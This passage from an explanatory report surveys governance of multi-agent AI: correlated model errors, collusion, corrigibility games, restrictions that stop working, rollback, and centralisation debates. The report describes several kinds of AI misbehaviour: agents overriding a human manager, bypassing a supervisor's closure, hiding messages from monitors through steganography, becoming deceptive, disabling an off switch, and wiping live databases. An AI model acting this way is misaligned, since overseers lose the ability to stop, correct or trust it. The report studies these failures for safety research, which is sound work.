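Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. On their scale, where a single agent scores 1, independent teams scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. However, the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the scores did not help to predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams. Nobody checked the independent teams' answers, which may explain their high score better than the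 lack of a central coordinator does.

The researchers controlled every agent in every team, so the experiment did not compare concentrated with dispersed power. A company could run a "decentralised" team entirely on its own servers. But the results are encouraging for anyone who wants to spread a team among several owners, because decentralised teams did almost as well as centralised ones on financial analysis and software repair, and better on the other three tasks in the table. These results may hold only while all the agents have the same goal. Agents whose owners had conflicting interests might bargain, withhold information or lie.

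### Different models, similar mistakes

Spreading agents among several developers is safer if the developers' models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that they often fail in the same way. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

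One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A directory that listed only each agent's owner would not reveal a similarity like this.

Many decision-makers can behave like one if they use similar models. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market with up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some agreement is reasonable, because a strong applicant should impress several employers. But when the models make the same mistake about an applicant, that person may be rejected wherever they apply.

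An agent market would need AI judges to settle disputes about stakes, and their errors are correlated too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. The average correlation in this panel was 0.391, so its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

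All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of questions that all nine missed would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8%. Some of the errors may have been reasonable readings, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

Choosing a checker from a different model family does little to reduce the false claims that both models accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models'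 judgements.

If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). If each checker accepts 20% of false claims, for example, the share that both accept is 4% when their errors are uncorrelated and 20% when their errors are perfectly correlated.

| Checkers | False claims that both accept |
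|---|---|
| 20% error rate, correlation 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% error rate, correlation 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% error rate, correlation 0.36 | 4.2% |

Halving each checker's error rate helps much more than choosing checkers from different model families, but these tests measured only accidental errors. Variety may be more valuable against sabotage, because a developer that built a secret loyalty into its own model usually couldn't put it in a rival's.

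Combining models can also work well on some tasks. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, though a user would still need some way to tell which model was right. On a set of mathematics problems, however, all the models tested failed on the same 5.2%, so no method of voting or choosing between models could score above 94.8%.

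### Collusion without a conspiracy

Agents with different owners might also work together in ways that harm everyone else. Hammond and colleagues call this *collusion*, where agents cooperate when they should be competing, as when sellers keep prices high together. They distinguish it from failures to cooperate, which they call *miscoordination* when the agents have the same goal and *conflict* when their goals differ.

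Drexler considers collusion between AI systems fragile and easy to disrupt. This is plausible for a secret plot among many different systems, because one of them might refuse or report the others. It is less plausible if the agents are copies of one model, because they would probably all make the same decision.

Agents can collude without agreeing to. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, just by observing the market. Investigators would find no messages to intercept and no informants. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of the agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception, and some formed coalitions. This was only one simulation, and Ruan is promoting a product as the remedy.

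Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching the market's records for suspicious patterns, such as circular trades or matching prices. Correlated models make this harder, because two sellers that use the same model and have the same costs might set the same high price even if neither is responding to the other. Customers would pay that price whether or not the sellers were responding to each other. To find out whether they were, an investigator would need to know which model each agent used, and perhaps to rerun the agents separately.

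### Are interactions easier to inspect than thoughts?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a society of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because regulators can watch the transactions between agents without understanding what happens inside each one. This is a good argument for dividing up the work. When one agent asks another for data, an inspector can read the request and block it without stopping a third. If one system did the whole job, the same step might happen inside the model, in numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Drexler similarly held that a system can be transparent even if its components are not.

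But agents may exchange far more messages than people can read. The market would then need AI monitors, which might share the agents' blind spots. Agents can also hide messages in innocent-looking text, a technique called *steganography*. Reid and colleagues list it among the ways agents might evade monitoring, and warn that agents' communication could drift until people no longer understand it.

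A monitor can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, the monitor can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

Gorbett and colleagues caught more of these errors when they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal signals instead of relying on the models' written answers. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Inspectors of an agent market would therefore have good reason to ask for access to the models as well as the transaction records.

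Who does the inspecting also matters. A company that runs a million copies of its model on its own servers may have excellent records of everything they do, but those records give outsiders no check on the company unless it has to show them to somebody else.

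## Can a group of learning agents stay restrictable as it grows?

Good records help a supervisor only if the supervisor can act on them. An agent might resist an instruction to stop. Even if no agent resists, a group of agents that keeps learning might find a way around a restriction that used to work. Most of the theory begins with a single agent and a single off switch.

### Why an agent might accept being stopped

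An agent can't finish its task after somebody switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that uncertainty about what people want can outweigh this reason. The agent in the game can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. It aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know how good or bad the action would be.

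Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a human who knows the truth will allow a good action and block a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The agent therefore gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the off switch alone. This gain is a form of option value that comes from the human's information.

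The gain from waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the agent does better by acting alone once the human errs more than 40% of the time. A more confident agent tolerates fewer errors. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8, and waiting beats that only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. An agent that is certain will defer only to a human who never errs. People would sometimes want an agent not to defer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

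Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible, because an agent that has no idea what people want is useless to them. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent could learn what the human wants another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

Even with a perfectly rational human, an agent may do better by not always asking permission if each side knows something the other doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human wants an agent to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the agent knows which version the deletion code suits. If the agent always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the request, and the two can do better if the agent sometimes runs the code without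 asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step the agent acts or asks, and the human trusts or checks. When the two learned independently in a test environment, the agent learned to ask and the human to check near danger, with no safety violations.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if each member would be corrigible on its own.

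In their example, two agents each manage an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign without permission, cancel it, or ask a human marketing manager for permission. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. The manager sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives agent 1's expected payoffs.

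| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Cancel | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If agent 2 cancels, agent 1 does slightly better by asking. Otherwise, agent 1 does better by launching, because a manager given the choice might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. Both agents therefore override the manager, and no other pair of fixed choices is stable.

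The example is close to a boundary, because even alone, either agent would stop asking if it expected its campaign to gain more than 0.50. But Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures under several other rules for combining the agents' actions. They also prove that deference carries over to groups of any size when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. However, a fixed bonus of only 0.15 for acting together can break this deference, because an agent that expects 0.40 from its own action will no longer defer when the other one acts.

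Better human judgement doesn't always help either. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) found cases in which two agents, unsure whether their interests conflicted, became less willing to ask the human as the human became more rational. The paper also studied an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. If this agent has any doubt about the payoffs, it will ask a fully rational human who is on its side, but it gains nothing by asking one who chooses at random.

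The agents in these two papers have fixed beliefs. Dable-Heath and colleagues raise the possibility that learning agents could stop meeting the conditions under which they defer.

### When a restriction stops working

A restriction can also fail in a group whose agents all follow the rules. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a delivery system in which planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes while deliveries continue elsewhere.

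As the agents learn, checkers save verified routes for reuse, and repair agents get better at restoring failed links. Deliveries speed up, and in normal operation they all comply with the rules. But when the supervisor next closes a region, vehicles keep going there because a checker sends a saved route to a dispatcher over a repaired link. Each agent is doing its job, and the original design treats a route as valid once a checker has verified it. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer closes the region.

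Withholding routes worked only while deliveries depended on new routes. Han and Boyle suggest a *dispatch gate*, which lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorisation for its destination. The checkers can keep their saved routes, since a route is no use without the authorisation, and better planning doesn't weaken the gate. Han and Boyle acknowledge that the gate is easy to add once somebody knows about the bypass, but it is difficult to know about the bypass beforehand.

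They call a multi-agent system *reversible* if an authorised supervisor can withdraw one of the group's capabilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restart useful cooperation under fresh authority. The agents don't have to forget anything. The definition assumes that an authorised supervisor exists, so it doesn't cover the ownerless systems described earlier.

### The revocability frontier

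Han and Boyle measure each possible intervention in two ways. Its *risk* is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still happens within a fixed period, given the ways in which the agents might adapt. Its *service* is the amount of useful work that continues. Somebody sets a risk ceiling *ε* and a service floor *u*, and the interventions that satisfy both form the set

*F* = {*J* : Risk(*J*) ≤ *ε* and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*},

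where *J* is an intervention that the supervisor has authority to use. The group stays reversible only if this set has at least one member at every stage of its growth.

The figures below are invented. Suppose the supervisor wants at most a 1% chance that a vehicle enters a closed region, and wants to keep at least 80% of normal service.

| Intervention | Risk before learning | Service before learning | Risk after learning | Service after learning |
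|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 90% | 30% | 95% |
| Withhold routes and erase saved ones | 0.5% | 90% | 0.9% | 60% |
| Dispatch gate | 0.8% | 85% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Withholding routes is enough before the agents learn, but afterwards it leaves too much risk. Erasing the saved routes at that point disrupts too much service, because deliveries everywhere have come to depend on them. Only the gate keeps both the risk and the disruption within their limits.

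The *revocability frontier* is the lowest risk the supervisor can achieve at each level of service. To keep 80% of service after the agents learn, the supervisor has to accept a 30% risk without the gate and a 0.8% risk with it. Throughput and compliance in normal operation could look the same in both cases, so the company might not discover the difference until it tried to close a region.

The answer also depends on where someone sets the limits. If the floor were 60%, erasing the saved routes would meet it, and the company could say it had never lost control. Han and Boyle therefore want a named party to be responsible for the limits, because the limits determine whose risk and whose service count. The worst-case risk will be hard to measure, since a test covers only the adaptations somebody thought to include.

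A restriction may also work without the supervisor being able to show that it does. If a dispatcher has passed its authority to another agent and the records omit this, the gate might still stop every vehicle, but the supervisor can't rule out that the other agent bypasses it. Han and Boyle propose a *revocability record* for each restriction, which would list what the restriction blocks, the assumptions about the agents it depends on, the evidence that it works, and the events that should prompt a new check. For the gate, these events would include any new communication link and any new delegation of dispatch authority.

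### Handing over control before the old method fails

If growth is going to make a restriction useless, the supervisor needs a replacement first. Han and Boyle call this a *control handoff*. In the delivery system, it would go as follows:

1. The company tests that the gate stops vehicles bound for a closed region and lets the others through.
2. The supervisor receives the right to use the gate.
3. The gate takes over any closures already in force.
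4. The company stops relying on withheld routes once the switch leaves no gap.

If the checkers began saving routes on Monday and the gate opened on Friday, the supervisor might be unable to close a region during those four days, though nothing would look wrong.

Repair agents complicate the handover because they look for another path when one fails, and a restriction has to hold on every path. If the supervisor cuts a link to stop deliveries, a repair agent may treat the cut as an ordinary fault and build a new link. Han and Boyle suggest letting repair agents propose changes, while a supervisory process that the agents can't modify installs only those that keep existing restrictions in force.

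Han and Boyle offer a research agenda but have run no experiments, so they don't show how often learning defeats a restriction in practice. They propose copying a group of agents at one point in its history, varying what the copies save and delegate, and giving every copy the same order to stop something. Researchers could then compare groups built only for performance with groups that use fixed gates, periodic checks or planned handovers. If planned handovers did no better than a fixed gate, companies could use the cheaper gate.

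### Should stopping be easier than restarting?

Han and Boyle argue that stopping should need less evidence than restarting. Suppose closing a region for a day costs $1,000, and sending vehicles there when it is dangerous costs $50,000. It is then worth closing the region when the chance of danger is above 2% and reopening it when the chance is below 2%. One unconfirmed report could raise the chance above 2%, but it may take a careful inspection to bring it back below.

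They also suggest, as a default for debate, giving the right to restrict and the right to restore to different parties. The first party could immediately impose a restriction that others had authorised in advance for a specified risk, and a review would follow. Reopening would need new evidence and independent approval. The delivery system could reuse route knowledge that it still trusted, but would have to reject any approvals issued before the closure. The supervisor would also have to confirm that the next closure would work.

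Making a region easy to close invites abuse. A competitor could report false dangers to keep it closed, or an official could threaten closures to extract favours, and a later review wouldn't bring back the lost deliveries. Giving the rights to stop and restart to different people also makes a mistaken stop harder to correct, because the person who ordered it can't cancel it. If one person can close a region in a minute but a committee needs three weeks to reopen it, that person effectively has the power to close it for three weeks. Stopping may also be unsafe if people in the region are waiting for medicine, so an off switch is useful only if the person holding it has good enough judgement.

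Restricting the quick stop to a specified risk would prevent anyone from using it to halt the whole company. A closure could also lapse after a few days unless independent reviewers confirmed it. Automatic expiry would limit abuse, but it would also reopen the region without the new evidence that Han and Boyle want. It seems reasonable for an ordinary delivery service, but for a system that could do irreversible harm, it would be safer to keep the restriction in place and give the reviewers a deadline.

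### Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't repair the damage it has already caused. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. A supervisor may also have almost no time to react. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) described a coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

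A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state, and *rollback* means returning to it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its computing environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. But rollback can't change anything outside the saved copy, such as a bank's records or a message in someone's inbox.

For outside effects, an agent needs *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. The standard method, the *saga* (1987), breaks a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that reverses its effects. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM prepares these reversing steps when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues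 that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the reversing steps and fill in their details, and that the model can get both wrong.

Restoring a checkpoint can also cause new harm. An agent restored to an earlier state may have no record of a payment it made afterwards, and pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment, and a system called ACRFence that guards against such failures. Rollback may also give an agent back a permission that a supervisor cancelled after the checkpoint was saved. ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible effects and checks it when restoring an agent, but somebody first has to identify which effects are irreversible.

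Undoing one agent's work is harder in a group. If a dispatching agent has already sent a vehicle along a planning agent's bad route, rolling back the planner doesn't recall the vehicle. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that operators may have to coordinate the reversal with other agents' actions. It proposes classifying actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

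### Penalising actions that close off options

Designers can also try to make agents avoid irreversible actions. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed penalising an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. For example, a factory robot given the wrong objective might break an expensive machine, and correcting the objective afterwards wouldn't mend the machine. Breaking it would affect how well the robot could pursue many other goals, so the penalty can discourage this even if nobody wrote a rule about machines.

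The agent chooses its action *a* to maximise

*R*(*a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(∅).

*R* is the ordinary reward, *Qᵢ* measures how well the agent could then pursue other goal *i*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are three other goals, and the robot could score 10 on each if it did nothing. A shortcut that breaks the machine would reduce these scores to 4, 9 and 5. The total change is 12 out of 30, or 0.4. If *λ* is 0.67, the penalty is about 0.27, which reduces the shortcut's reward from 1 to 0.73. A slower route that damages nothing and has a reward of 0.9 would be better.

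Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and found that five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. One of the tests had an off switch that would end the run unless the agent disabled it. An agent that looked several steps ahead left the switch alone, although this meant failing its task. An agent penalised only for losing abilities disabled the switch, because staying on didn't reduce its abilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) found that a similar penalty could restrain coding agents instructed to plant security flaws, but the agents then solved fewer tasks.

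Penalizing each agent for changes to its own options might not protect the options of the group's supervisor. In the delivery system, the supervisor needs to be able to close a region. A checker can help take away that ability by saving a route, even if doing so barely changes what the checker itself can do.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds the supervisor's options into the agent's objectives. In order of priority, the agent should defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes and do its task. The objectives are weighted so that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. The agent must pass the same objectives on to any agent it creates.

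Nayebi proves that this agent will defer in a single decision, even if the human and the agent have different information. But the agent waits for approval whenever it can, which could overwhelm the people who have to answer.

The proof for longer tasks is much less useful. It requires safety margins larger than anything the agent could gain or lose later. With Nayebi's ranking of the weights, the margins can be that large only if the agent values each step less than a ninth as much as the step before. Even then, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra step, so it soon becomes too high to guarantee anything.

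Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave after an attacker has altered it, but checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible. This is a reason to check a group that keeps learning before each update, as Han and Boyle propose, rather than certify it as safe once at the start.

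## When is centralised control the safer choice?

Checking a group of agents before each update is easier if one operator runs them all. That operator can also patch or withdraw every copy at once, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. The main argument for centralised control, though, is that it limits how many people could cause a disaster.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,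 and Bostrom regards it as luck that these are hard to produce.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns. States also can't reliably cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

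If AI produced such a technology, the risk would depend heavily on how many people had access. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model to attempt mass murder, and nobody screens its users. The chance that at least one user would attempt it is 1% with 10,000 users, 63% with a million and almost 100% with ten million. For a similar danger in biology, Bostrom proposes ending sales of machines that make DNA and having a few closely monitored providers make it for customers instead. A company that offers a model only through an API does much the same.

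In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom argues that for the most dangerous technologies, only constant surveillance of everyone might be enough to prevent catastrophe. He imagines a device worn around the neck that sends video and sound to AI monitors, and calculates that at $140 per person per year it would cost less than 1% of world output. He doesn't recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and warns that a world government could become a single point of failure, because a bad regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

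The hypothesis supports less centralisation than it first seems to. It calls for a body that can suppress acts a very large majority condemns, such as making a plague, but that body needn't also control what schoolchildren learn about politics from a model. Centralisation within each country also does little about dangers from states. If a new weapon gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, governments with perfect control at home would still have a reason to strike. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people.

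### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone means well, a mistake is more likely when more people can act alone. Suppose *N* developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Because any one of them can publish it, the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95^*N*, which is 5% with one developer, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

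Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

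Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem, because one mistaken refusal blocks a beneficial release. Putting one developer in charge would avoid both problems, but a vote can work much better. With five developers acting alone, the chance of a harmful release is 23%. If one of them decides for all five, it is 5%. If they follow a majority vote, the chance falls to 0.12%, because at least three must be wrong at once. A mistake they all share would reduce this advantage, as it does for any group of approvers. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a strong argument against letting many developers each decide alone, but a weak one for giving the decision to one of them.

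Developers who can't hold a vote can still be more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how valuable an action should seem before someone takes it, when estimates of its value are typically off by about 1 unit. If two people could act, each should do so only if the action seems worth at least 0.54 units. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 unit. But using these thresholds requires each developer to know roughly how many others could act, and to trust them to follow the same rule.

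Someone also has to decide who votes. If three companies could release a model and two wanted to, a vote among the three would approve the release, even if almost all of the millions of people it would affect were opposed.

One objection is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. For AI, publishing a dangerous model is different from reporting misconduct. An engineer who tells a regulator about a model's secret loyalty is also acting alone, but the regulator can investigate before anyone does anything irreversible.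 Rules against unilateral release shouldn't discourage such reports.

### Racing to build it first

Competition can also make each developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's *enmity*, *e*, measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

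When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *s* is the safety level, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the expected loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams would therefore take every precaution, while five would choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60% chance of disaster.

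The table applies the formulas for all three states of knowledge to a fierce race (*µ* = 2, *e* = 1) and to a mild one (*µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5), where skill matters more.

| What each team knows | Fierce, two teams | Fierce, five teams | Mild, two teams | Mild, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

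More teams usually mean more danger, but in the mild race, five teams are safer than two if each knows only its own skill. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

In all of these examples, knowing more about rivals increases the risk, because a leader who sees a close competitor takes fewer precautions. Letting outsiders inspect AI companies could therefore add to the risk, since rivals can also use published test scores to see how close they are. But secrecy makes it harder for the teams to trust one another, and trust reduces enmity. When nobody knows anyone's skill, the risk depends only on *µ* and on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Rivals could reduce enmity without merging, by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

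A lone team would be perfectly safe in this model only because, in the model, full precautions always succeed and a team with no competitors has no reason to skip them. Real developers make mistakes even when they aren't hurrying, and the model leaves out what the winner might do with its power. It gives a good reason to reduce racing, but it can't show that a monopoly would be safe.

### Should there be one Western project?

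Some people would merge the leading AI projects to end the race between them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that a single project would have fewer benefits over several than one might expect. Teams within one project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several projects down without merging them. Competition also encourages some good behaviour, as companies inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

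If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a lead over China long enough to let it pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own, and it would be politically hard to pause an American project founded to beat China.

Security is the best argument for a single project. It would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and probably the government's best protection. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%. A single project would be safer if its own risk stayed below 23%. This seems achievable, although a more valuable target would attract more serious attackers, and sooner. Forethought adds that a very large project could be harder to defend than several small ones because it would have more staff and buildings.

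However, if there were only one project, a theft, error or takeover there would affect everything that depended on it. No competing project could expose misconduct, such as a secret loyalty. The rest of the world might also get worse AI services, since the project would face no competitive pressure to sell its best systems.

Good design could reduce these dangers. For example, many companies could adapt the project's model and compete to sell access to it, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a project with no competitors could abandon such rules more easily than a company in a competitive market could stop serving its customers. Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. The conclusion depends on whether a small increase in the risk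 of dictatorship outweighs a small decrease in the risk of theft or of an AI takeover, and nobody has good estimates of either change.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI began improving itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having chosen one. Who controls the project would then matter much more. Several countries could run it together, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for doing so. Joint ownership would make it harder for one country to misuse the project, but the members would have to settle the same questions about vetoes and collusion as governments that share control of chips.

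### How many people's values should count?

A sole controller might be competent and careful but still want the wrong things. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that 10,000 to a million people should share power over the long-term future, if they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

In one of the models behind this estimate, a few people would devote most of their resources to pursuing the best values, and a few others have equally demanding aims that conflict with those values. Everyone else is content with a modest share, so the two small groups divide what is left. If each group makes up one person in 10,000, a single ruler drawn at random would achieve 0.01% of the possible value on average. If power were shared among randomly drawn people instead, the average would be 1% with 100 people, 43% with 10,000, and 50% with a million.

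Larger groups are also more likely to include somebody who wants to destroy everything. If one person in a million would do so and could do it alone, the average would barely change for a group of 10,000 but would fall from 50% to 18% for a group of a million. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do this alone.

These figures are highly speculative, and they assume that a correct set of values exists and that a few people would find it. They also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. Forethought thinks that counting these would make the best number higher. The more dependable result is that the largest gains come from avoiding very small groups, particularly since the members of a small group that seized power would probably be much alike.

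Some powers over an AI system can be shared widely while others are held by a few people. Moral diversity is a reason to let many people, perhaps a million, vote on what the system is for. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to let only a few officials, acting together, release its weights.

### Ostrom's middle position

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation water without a government or private owners in charge. Many of these arrangements failed, but some lasted for centuries. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* identifies three things the lasting ones had in common: the people who used the resource governed it, they learned what the rules should be by using it, and they had several overlapping ways to catch violations.

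The lasting arrangements were often *polycentric*, meaning that several bodies had authority over different matters and none had authority over everything. In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers divide up the water in each canal. A separate court, which has met every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral for at least five centuries, settles disputes between the associations but doesn't manage the canals.

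Cosmos Institute would have many institutions govern most uses of AI. For example, cancer doctors would set the rules for AI in cancer care, because they find out what works by treating patients. A licensing body could refuse to approve a clinic that used an unsafe tool, and an insurer could charge the clinic more. Each AI company would then have to satisfy many institutions and couldn't just capture one regulator. States, acting together where necessary, would be responsible for securing the most powerful models' weights and limiting those models' most dangerous abilities.

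This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it has two weaknesses. Ostrom's farmers wanted the water to last, whereas a profession may want to keep AI out to protect its members' jobs. And as Cosmos Institute concedes, a handful of companies would still build the best models, however many institutions governed the use of AI. Doctors who refuse to use a model, for example, can't stop its developer from training the next one.

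### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and other partners for defensive work, and to roughly 40 more organisations that maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to people who would not use them safely, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that defenders could prepare.

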